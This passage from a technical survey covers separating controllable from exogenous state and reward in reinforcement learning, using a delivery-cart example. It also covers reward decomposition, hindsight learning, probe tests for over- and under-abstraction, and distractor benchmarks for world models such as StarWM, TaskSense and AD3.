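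Reward can also be correlated with something irrelevant. Suppose an agent trains from morning to afternoon and improves, earning a reward in 10% of steps in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, when the shadows on the road are long. With equally many steps from both periods, seeing the shadows reduces the uncertainty about the reward from 0.61 to 0.51 nats. TIA's adversarial loss then pushes the shadows out of the distractor model and into $s^+$, even though they don't affect any delivery. Mixing old and new policies at every time of day would remove this correlation.

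IFactor made the opposite mistake in its RoboDesk test, where the robot had to press a button to turn a screen green. It put the screen's colour in an irrelevant block and kept the robot arm and the button in the relevant ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the colour adds no information about the reward once the model represents the arm pressing the button. This is correct for the training data and makes the representation smaller. But if the button stopped working, a policy that received only the relevant blocks could not detect that the screen had not turned green.

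## When the reward itself contains uncontrollable variation

Reward can also vary for reasons that no decision affects. Suppose the cart's owner earns an extra 5 at every step when the sun shines, whatever the cart does, and that the sun shines with probability 1/2. At the crossing, driving still earns 1 on green and −1 on red, and waiting earns 0.

Predicting the reward for driving without knowing the weather adds 6.25 to the mean squared error, while not knowing the light adds only 1. If an encoder can represent only one of them, training it to predict reward favours the weather, but the light is the right choice for control. A cart that sees the light can drive on green and wait on red, which adds an average of 0.5 per step to the reward from the weather, while seeing only the weather adds nothing. Bisimulation also favours the weather, because it places sunny and cloudy states 5 apart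 and red and green states only 2 apart.

The weather is therefore relevant to the reward but not to the choice of action. Comparing the rewards of two actions in the same situation distinguishes the two kinds of relevance. Driving instead of waiting changes the reward by the same amount in sun and under cloud, but it adds 1 when the light is green and subtracts 1 when it is red.

### Splitting the reward into two parts

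Dietterich and colleagues worked out in 2018 when an agent can ignore this kind of income. They use the looser definition of exogenous, so the exogenous part $e$ may influence the endogenous part $s$. They also assume that the reward is a sum,

$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(e) + r_{\text{end}}(s,e,a),$$

where both terms may be random but have finite variance. Let $V_h(s,e)$ be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect with $h$ steps left. Then $V_h(s,e) = V^{\text{exo}}_h(e) + V^{\text{end}}_h(s,e)$, with

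$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\text{exo}}_h(e) &= \mathbb E[r_{\text{exo}}(e)] + \gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V^{\text{exo}}_{h-1}(e')\bigr],\\
V^{\text{end}}_h(s,e) &= \max_a\Bigl\{\mathbb E[r_{\text{end}}(s,e,a)] + \gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V^{\text{end}}_{h-1}(s',e')\bigr]\Bigr\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The proof works backwards from the last step. There, $r_{\text{exo}}(e)$ is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. At earlier steps the expected future exogenous reward can move outside too, because actions do not affect $e'$.

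The first equation describes a process with rewards but no choices. The second describes a decision problem, the endogenous MDP, and every optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

The exogenous state still appears in the second equation. If wind pushes the cart, the best action may depend on the wind even when the wind itself contributes no reward. Dietterich and colleagues therefore let every agent in their experiments see the full state and changed only the reward it learned from. An encoder can drop an exogenous feature only if the feature affects neither $r_{\text{end}}$ nor the endogenous part, directly or through other exogenous features. The sunshine in this example meets that condition.

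The estimate of the exogenous reward does not have to be accurate. Subtracting any function of $e$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the function's expected total is the same under every policy. Mistaking a controllable feature for an exogenous one is more dangerous, because if the subtracted amount depends on the cart's position, it can cancel the reward for reaching the destination.

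### When removing the exogenous reward helps

Variable income makes it harder to see what an action achieved, so an agent needs more trials to average it away. Dietterich and colleagues analysed the simplest version of this problem, which is to estimate the value of a fixed policy from $N$ independent runs. Let $B$ be the total discounted reward in one run. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

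$$N \ge \frac{\operatorname{Var}[B]}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Write $B = B_{\text{exo}} + B_{\text{end}}$ for the two parts of the total. Removing the exogenous part lowers the required number of runs exactly when

$$\operatorname{Var}[B_{\text{exo}}] > -2\operatorname{Cov}[B_{\text{exo}}, B_{\text{end}}].$$

Suppose the endogenous total has a variance of 1 and the weather income is independent of it, with a variance of 9. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound requires 20,000 runs with the full reward and 2,000 with the endogenous reward alone.

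Now suppose sunshine also brings out pedestrians who slow the cart, so the two totals tend to move in opposite directions. If each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.8, the full total has a variance of $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$. The bound is then 800 runs with the full reward and 2,000 without the weather income, so removing that income makes evaluation slower.

Dietterich and colleagues also derive recursive formulas for the variance and the covariance, which can be used to check the condition from every starting state if the model is known. They think similar speed-ups are likely for all reinforcement learning algorithms, but the theorem covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

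### Finding the exogenous variables

Sometimes an engineer can list the exogenous variables. Otherwise, an algorithm must find them in recorded transitions. Dietterich and colleagues assume that the state is a vector of $d$ numbers and that each exogenous variable is a weighted sum of those numbers. They look for as much exogenous variation as possible, while requiring that the next exogenous state depend only on the current one. They test this requirement with partial correlation, which measures how strongly the next exogenous state varies with the action and the rest of the state after accounting for the current exogenous state.

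The global algorithm first tries to treat all $d$ dimensions as exogenous. If even the best choice of directions has a partial correlation above a threshold, usually 0.05, the algorithm tries $d-1$ dimensions, and so on. This can take $d$ difficult optimisations.

The faster stepwise algorithm looks for one direction at a time:

1. Among the directions at right angles to those already examined, find the one whose next value is least correlated with the action.
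2. Test that direction again, this time against both the action and the rest of the state.
3. Keep it if it passes, and repeat until no directions are left.

The second test detects indirect control. If the cart's action changes its velocity now and its position one step later, the next position may not correlate with the current action, but it depends on the velocity.

Both algorithms then fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the exogenous variables, and the agent learns from the part of the reward that the regression doesn't predict. Partial correlation can miss nonlinear effects, and pixels are not a linear mixture of positions and weather, so a camera image would first need an encoder. The codes in Zhang and colleagues' linear theory, which match the true state up to a rotation, would be a natural input to these algorithms.

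### How well the algorithms worked

The most realistic test used a simulated mobile phone network, which Dietterich and colleagues built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent sets the signal threshold at which users may switch to another frequency band, and it loses reward for every user with low bandwidth. It cannot control how many people use the network. Agents that learned from the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, the agent that learned from the full reward had achieved 73% of their improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

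On an artificial system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, both algorithms also clearly outperformed learning from the full reward, though no agent came near the optimal policy in the time allowed. In a route-planning test, both algorithms matched an agent that knew the true split. Traffic in this test was a single number added to the reward, the same for every road the car could take. Real congestion differs between roads and would affect the choice of route, so the test relied on the condition most doubtful in practice.

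Another test deliberately violated the covariance condition. The variance of the exogenous total was 0.235, below the 0.388 needed for removal to help. As the theory predicts, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward. But agents that used the estimated split did as well as the agent with the full reward. Dietterich and colleagues suggest that the algorithms had discovered additional exogenous state, which is hard to reconcile with a system that has only two variables, one of which responds directly to the action. A simpler explanation lies in the regression, which subtracts whatever leaves the least variance in the one-step rewards and so tends to keep any part of the exogenous reward that offsets variation in the rest.

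A 2023 follow-up proved the correctness of algorithms that find the exogenous and endogenous parts of a linear mixture. The algorithms found large exogenous parts when run during learning on a range of synthetic problems, and again sped up learning substantially.

### Rewards that do not split

The additive form stops being useful in the traffic light example. We can always write the reward as a sum by setting $r_{\text{exo}} = 0$, but no choice of $r_{\text{exo}}$ removes the light from $r_{\text{end}}$, because the light changes the difference in reward between driving and waiting. The same is true of a market price. If the cart can sell spare battery charge at price $p$, selling two units instead of none earns $2p$. The agent needs the price to decide whether to sell now or keep the charge, even if its own sales are too small to move the market.

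In the inventory example from *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, the reward combines sales revenue with the costs of storing goods and running out of them, so it depends on customer demand, which the shop cannot control. Ordering ten more units is profitable if demand is high and wasteful if it is low.

When exogenous features can affect decisions, the agent must also learn how they behave. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning. The leading terms depend on the size of the exogenous state space alone, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. PPE's data requirement, however, did not grow with the number of exogenous states. The results are compatible because PPE only has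 to reach every endogenous state, which the exogenous part of its model cannot influence.

### Replaying recorded demand

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, study problems in which exogenous data drive the decision. They warn that filtering such data out produces policies that ignore demand, which perform very poorly. In their model, the next endogenous state and the reward are known functions,

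$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t, \xi_t),$$

and the only unknown is the distribution of the exogenous inputs $\xi_t$, such as customers' orders. Both functions may also depend on earlier inputs. The agent sees past inputs but must act before it sees $\xi_t$.

Because actions do not affect the inputs, one can replay a recorded day of orders and calculate what any other policy would have earned. The agent doesn't need to explore, and the recordings are useful even if the policy in use at the time was poor. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) relies on the same property. In its setting, costs and transitions are also differentiable, so the recordings can be used to calculate both a policy's value and the gradients for improving the policy.

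Replay also removes additive exogenous income without identifying it. If we evaluate two actions on the same recorded day, the owner's weather income appears in both totals and cancels when we compare them. Demand remains in the comparison wherever it changes which action is better. But replay would mislead an agent whose decisions affect the recorded inputs, such as a seller large enough to move the market price. Sinclair and colleagues call the independence of demand a first-order approximation.

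### Planning with the future known

Hindsight learning adds a planner that is given the rest of the recording and calculates the highest possible total reward from any state. For each action, the method adds the immediate reward to the planner's total for the next state. It averages these sums over recordings to get a score $Q^\dagger(s,a)$, then trains a policy to choose actions with high scores using only past information.

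Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with a boat that must choose a route before the crew knows the wind. The table shows the average duration of the trip:

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

In hindsight, route 1 is better 51% of the time, but only by 1. Copying the most frequent hindsight choice would therefore wrongly select route 1, while averaging the scores selects route 2.

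They also argue that comparing both routes under the same wind takes fewer samples, because the durations typically rise and fall together. In their table, however, the average durations move in opposite directions, since an east wind slows route 1 and speeds up route 2. With these numbers, replaying $n$ winds on both routes estimates the difference in average duration with a variance of about $2500/n$, the same as $n$ real trips divided equally between the routes. Pairing would help the cart if rain delayed both of its routes by ten minutes, because the delay would cancel.

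The scores are too optimistic because the planner has access to the future. Suppose the cart can take a job with a reward of 0.7, or drive to a fork and guess which of two equally likely customers will order. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The fork's expected reward is 0.5, but a planner that is given the customer in advance values it at 1, so hindsight learning chooses the fork and earns 0.2 less on average than it would from the job.

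Overestimating every action by the same amount would not change which one scores highest. Sinclair and colleagues therefore define the hindsight bias as the overestimate for the highest-scoring action minus the overestimate for the truly best action. In this example it is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. They prove that the expected sum of these biases bounds the total loss. In some packing problems the loss stays constant as the number of steps grows, but in other problems it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

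### Hiring, airline seats and data centres

Two of their tests were small enough to calculate the optimal policy. In one, an employer sees candidates one at a time and may hire at most 60% of them. In the other, an airline accepts or rejects booking requests. The table shows how far each method fell short of the optimal reward:

| Problem | Number of arrivals | Hindsight learning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
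| Hiring | 5 | 2.4% | 24.8% |
| Hiring | 10 | 2.1% | 25.1% |
| Hiring | 100 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Airline | 5 | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| Airline | 10 | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| Airline | 100 | 13.3% | 16.5% |

Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, used the same recordings, only one for hiring and 100 for the airline. The advantage of hindsight was largest when there were few arrivals and each recording contained little information. Both problems suit the hindsight method because their hindsight bias is known to be small.

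The third test assigned virtual machines to servers in a data centre, where nobody knew the bias in advance. In a simulation with 80 servers, hindsight learning used an average of 4.33 fewer servers than Best Fit, a common rule that picks the server with the least space left over. Even a planner that knew all future requests used only 4.96 fewer than Best Fit. Three standard reinforcement learning methods did worse than Best Fit.

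The gains were smaller on recordings from five real clusters, where the policy did not know how long each virtual machine would run. Over 44 days, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the clusters. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat Best Fit in only one cluster.

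## Testing whether a representation has separated the parts

The number of servers saved measures a whole system at once. When the result is poor, it doesn't show whether the policy chose badly or an encoder had already discarded something the policy needed. Training losses don't show this either, since a one-step inverse model can predict every action on the ring road while merging opposite stops. Judging a split requires tests of the representation itself:

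1. List the latent features and decide which should survive.
2. Check that a probe can decode each of those features from the codes.
3. Check that a probe cannot decode the distractors.
4. Replace the background and measure the change in control.
5. Change the reward and see what is missing.

Suppose we apply these steps to a delivery cart encoder that keeps the position and the lamp colour but loses the traffic light.

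### Deciding what should survive

What counts as an error depends on what the encoder is for. This encoder is perfect for recovering the controllable features without a reward. But if the task is to deliver without crossing on red, it makes two errors. It merges red and green, which is over-abstraction, and it separates three lamp colours that are irrelevant to the task, which is under-abstraction. Counting codes would not reveal that the encoder misses the traffic light's state, because it has 15 codes and the task needs only 10.

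For a given task, a feature belongs on the list if changing it alone can change the best action, now or later.

The list of features treated as relevant can itself be wrong. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated cheetah to run and marked only its body as relevant. It performed worse than an agent trained without distractions. Adding the ground to the list made learning faster and closed part of the gap, because running depends on contact with the ground. The designers had over-abstracted by leaving out a relevant feature, and probing for the features on their original list would not have revealed the omission.

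### Probing the codes

For the cart, a probe for the light would score 50%, no better than guessing, which shows over-abstraction. A probe for the eight cloud patterns should also score no better than guessing, or 12.5%, and a higher score would show under-abstraction. A poor score from a linear probe is stronger evidence that the information is missing if a small neural network also scores poorly.

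The test data can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the light is red half the time, and the cart spends 30% of its time waiting at the crossing, with the light red for 90% of that time. A probe that predicts red when the cart is waiting and green otherwise is right 74% of the time, even if the codes contain only the position. Test images should therefore vary the cart's position and the light's colour independently.

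Planning with a world model also uses predicted codes, which may contain less information than the codes of real images. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of code using images of a coloured shape on random video frames. The agent's actions changed the shape, size and colour. A probe on DreamerV3's codes named the shape correctly 69% of the time for real images and 29% of the time after 15 predicted steps, compared with 25% for guessing.

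The shape's position was random at every step, so it didn't help in modelling the dynamics. DreamerV3 still stored it, despite losing a feature the model needed. The probe predicted the position with a squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for always guessing the centre, so the codes explained about 92% of the variance in position.

### Replacing the background

The cleanest version of this test shows the same events against two backgrounds. Fechner and colleagues built their data sets this way, rendering every state once with distractors and once without, so any difference in the codes must come from the distractors. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test whether the code of an image with distractors is closest to the code of its clean counterpart. This retrieval test complements a probe, because a probe can detect a trace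 of the distractors too small to affect the distances a planner uses.

Worse control under a new background suggests under-abstraction, but the encoder may also be failing to recognise the cart because it was not trained on such images. Training on varied backgrounds and testing on new ones makes the second explanation less likely.

This test does not detect over-abstraction. An encoder that gives every image the same code is unaffected by any background, so the agent's score matters as well as how much it changes. The encoder with position and lamp also passes, because new clouds leave its codes unchanged. Changing only the traffic light from red to green would expose this encoder, because its code would stay the same when it should change.

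### Changing the reward

The last step is to freeze the encoder, train new policies on its output for several rewards, and compare them with policies trained on the true state. If a policy cannot match its counterpart however long it trains, the encoder has probably discarded information the task needs. Slower learning that eventually reaches the same performance may mean the encoder has kept irrelevant information.

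The table compares the encoder with one that keeps position and light and another that keeps all 240 states. All features are independent, each feature's values are equally likely, and the probes and policies are ideal. The rewards at the crossing are still 1 for driving on green, −1 for driving on red and 0 for waiting. The last row covers a single decision, in which a customer pays 1 if the cart changes its lamp to the next colour in a fixed cycle.

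| Test | Position and lamp | Position and light | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for position (guessing: 20%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for light (guessing: 50%) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for lamp (guessing: 33%) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Probe for clouds (guessing: 12.5%) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Do new clouds change the code? | No | No | Yes |
| Average reward per step at the crossing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
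| Average reward for the next lamp colour | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

If every trial reward depended only on position and lamp, the test would not detect the missing light. The encoder that keeps everything gets the maximum score for any of these rewards, but its 24 versions of each combination of position and light can slow the policy's learning, so researchers should report the amount of training needed along with the final score.

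### What video backgrounds can show

Published benchmarks mostly test the effect of the background. In the original DeepMind Control Suite, the background is plain and still, so nearly everything that moves is relevant to the task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds background videos, changing colours and a moving camera to six of its tasks. The physics stays the same, so a lower score points to a problem with perception. Even the best agents trained without distractions lost half their score when a new background was blended into the original at a weight of less than a tenth.

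These benchmarks are good at exposing under-abstraction, but like *DMC-VB* they can miss methods that discard too much. Stone and colleagues define distractions as variations that are irrelevant to the task and outside the agent's control, so a method that discards every exogenous feature can score well. Doing so loses little in the running and walking tasks, because the agent needs to see almost nothing but its own body.

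Adding more kinds of visual change to a test does not show whether a representation keeps things that matter to the task but that the agent cannot control. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven kinds, including changes to object colour, background colour, background video and camera position. None of these four makes something the agent cannot control newly relevant to the task.

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) tested the opposite combination, a background that is irrelevant but responds to the agent. The elapsed time and the agent's previous action determine which of 2,500 coloured grids appears. TIA, Denoised MDPs and DreamerV3 all did poorly. DreamerV3 reproduced the grids accurately but blurred the cheetah or left it out. An inverse model could also learn to encode this background, because it reveals part of the action.

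Hutson and colleagues' method measures how strongly each pixel affects the policy's actions and averages this effect over each object in the image. The world model then concentrates on reconstructing the objects that affect the actions most. Because the policy learns from reward, reward indirectly determines which objects count as relevant. The method did better than the other world models, though its results varied considerably between runs.

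### StarWM

StarWM, from September 2026, changes DreamerV3 so that only selected parts of an image enter the state used for planning. An attention module weights the cells of an 8 × 8 grid. Heavily weighted cells feed the latent state, and a separate branch handles the rest. That branch helps reconstruct the image during training, but the agent doesn't use it for planning.

An inverse loss and a temporal contrastive loss train the attention, so what counts as relevant depends on recorded actions and consistency over time. The rest of the model still learns to predict rewards, but the reward-prediction loss does not train the attention directly. The variant StarWM-R adds a reward loss to train the attention directly.

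In the test with coloured shapes, a probe on StarWM's codes identified the shape with 99.9% accuracy on real images and 99.6% after 15 predicted steps. The error in predicting the shape's random position was 0.066, close to the error from guessing. When the shape moved predictably instead, the codes retained its position, so the model does not discard all information about location.

Two control tasks test features that the agent does not move directly. In Reacher, an arm must touch a fixed target. In Ball-in-cup, the agent moves a cup and the ball follows passively. The table gives average returns over three runs, with background frames shown either in random order or as a video. R2-Dreamer is a version of Dreamer that does not reconstruct images.

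| Task and background | StarWM | StarWM-R | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, random frames | 690 | 657 | 450 | 66 |
| Reacher, video | 391 | 789 | 881 | 947 |
| Ball-in-cup, random frames | 98 | 303 | 23 | 239 |
| Ball-in-cup, video | 114 | 304 | 118 | 359 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute StarWM's results to the contrastive loss, which favours content that stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes. The Reacher target fits this description. A continuous video also identifies the episode, so it can take the target's place in the attention. The ball keeps moving, so it is lost with either background.

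In a separate test with a passive object, a probe recovered the object's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 when the background was random frames, but at most 0.13 when it was a video. A traffic light that changes during the trip resembles the ball, so the default StarWM would probably fail to represent it too.

Reward helped in three of the four cases, but Zhang and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it recovers all the failures. On Ball-in-cup with distractors, StarWM-R scored about a third of the 948 that StarWM scored with a clean background. On Reacher with video, ordinary DreamerV3 did better than StarWM-R.

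StarWM looks much stronger on tasks that involve only the agent's body. In Walker Walk, it scored 905 with video and 851 with random frames, while DreamerV3 scored 327 and 517. A benchmark of only such tasks would hide StarWM's main weakness.

### TaskSense

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, August 2026) also builds on DreamerV3 but filters the image before encoding it. It uses the previous latent state to predict an 8 × 8 mask, which darkens the parts of the next image that are expected to be unnecessary. A penalty favours small masks, and an inverse loss stops the mask from hiding everything, so information about relevance comes mainly from the agent's actions. The model reconstructs only the filtered image.

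On six control tasks with distracting backgrounds, TaskSense achieved an average return of 490 over five runs per task, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. About 96% of this gain came from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both methods scored below 2 on Hopper Hop.

Without distractions, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Islam and Huber describe the two as matched on nearly all tasks, but on Walker Run TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. The mask may have removed something useful, but that does not explain why TaskSense scored higher on the same task with distractions, at 531.

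TaskSense was tested with backgrounds that changed to a new random frame at every step. Islam and Huber consider this substantially harder than a continuous video, but the StarWM experiments suggest otherwise for DreamerV3. On four of the six main tasks, DreamerV3 scored lower with continuous video than with random frames, despite three times as much training. A test with continuous video would be needed to show whether TaskSense can ignore steady background motion, such as drifting clouds.

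Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat information relevant to control and information relevant to the task as interchangeable. The two differ for the cart, and TaskSense's penalty on mask size favours hiding a traffic light that does not affect the recorded actions. Once the mask hides the light, the encoder cannot recover its current colour from the image.

### Letting a person mark the relevant parts

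In Segmentation Dreamer (Kim et al., 2024), a person marks the objects that matter in one to ten example images, and a pretrained segmentation model then finds them in the other images. DreamerV3 still receives the full image but reconstructs only the marked objects. The person could mark the traffic light as well as the cart, so the method can keep features that are both exogenous and relevant.

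With exact masks from the simulator, the agents did about as well on most tasks with driving videos in the background as DreamerV3 did without distractions. The method also worked when reward was rare. In a task where the agent earns a reward only while a pole is upright, the method scored 521 with a single marked example, while none of the earlier methods in the comparison solved the task. This is good evidence that a person's knowledge can replace a weak reward signal, at least when the relevant objects are easy to name.

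The segmentation model sometimes misses a leg, and training on such a mask teaches the encoder to omit the leg. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second predictor of the mask and ignore the reconstruction error at pixels that this predictor marks as relevant but the segmentation model left out. This raised the score on Cheetah Run from 486 to 619. Applying the masks to the agent's input as well lowered the score on five of six tasks, probably because a mistake in the mask then hides part of the scene from the agent.

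Kim and colleagues note that the method is poorly suited to driving, where anything might be an obstacle and nobody can list every relevant object in advance.

### A distractor that looks like the agent

Background videos look very different from a simulated cheetah, so a method might separate the two by appearance alone. *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removed this clue by adding a recording of a second, similar agent to the background. In the cart example, the equivalent would be an identical cart with another driver.

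Their method, AD3, infers an "implicit action" for whatever the agent's own action does not explain. It then trains two world models, one driven by the agent's actions and the other by the implicit actions. The first also predicts the reward, and the policy uses only that model. AD3 therefore decides relevance from both actions and reward. These are average returns across four control tasks, calculated from the individual task scores:

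| Method | Video background | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 137 | 353 |
| TIA | 225 | 285 |
| Denoised MDP | 169 | 303 |
| AD3 | 379 | 426 |

Dreamer, which has no mechanism for separating the parts, did worst of these four with videos but second best with the look-alike. Success with a video background therefore doesn't reliably predict success with a similar agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that TIA struggles because its distractor model has to reconstruct the whole image. This works when distractors fill most of the image, but two similar agents take up about the same space, and TIA can swap them.

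They also varied the actions given to the distractor model. With the second agent's true actions, the models separated the two agents almost perfectly. With the controlled agent's actions, the two models swapped roles. With no actions, as in an Ex-BMDP, the relevant part kept both agents. This result does not refute the Ex-BMDP, because the experiment did not penalize the size of the relevant part.

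Shen and colleagues increased the number of look-alike distractors to eight and used language to specify what was relevant. Their model, ConfigWM, receives an image and a description of the task, and learns to predict the representation of the same image without the distractors. With eight distractors, it kept 83.8% of its distractor-free success rate, compared with 42.0% for the other models, even though all of them had trained with eight distractors. ConfigWM's encoder had extra information because it trained on matched clean images, which show exactly what to leave out. Such pairs are easy to make by pasting objects into a recording, but much harder to obtain on a real street.

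### When the view is blocked or the task changes

A passing van that hides the traffic light is a different kind of distractor, because the light stays hidden even if the model ignores the van. *CF-JEPA* found that separating out the background does not help when something covers the objects the task depends on. Segmentation can also fail when those objects are partly hidden. In Kim and colleagues' pole-balancing task, poorly trained agents often left the pole partly out of view at the edge of the track, where the segmentation model had trouble finding it.

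Tests with a blocked view need a different standard for success. Suppose the light changes colour with probability 0.05 per frame and the van hides it for ten frames. Even a model that remembers the last visible colour perfectly can name the current one only

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + 0.9^{10}\bigr) \approx 67\%$$

of the time. A probe that scores 67% therefore shows perfect memory, while 50% shows that the model has forgotten the light.

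A distractor can also become relevant later, as the clouds would if heavy rain began to flood part of the road. Changing the reward after training tests this case, and a probe on the discarded part of the representation shows whether the clouds are still stored there. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the policy see the distractor's state briefly during training, but they do not test this.

ConfigWM is designed to handle such changes through a new task description. The reported comparisons add distractors but keep each scene's description the same, so they do not test what happens when the target and a distractor swap roles.
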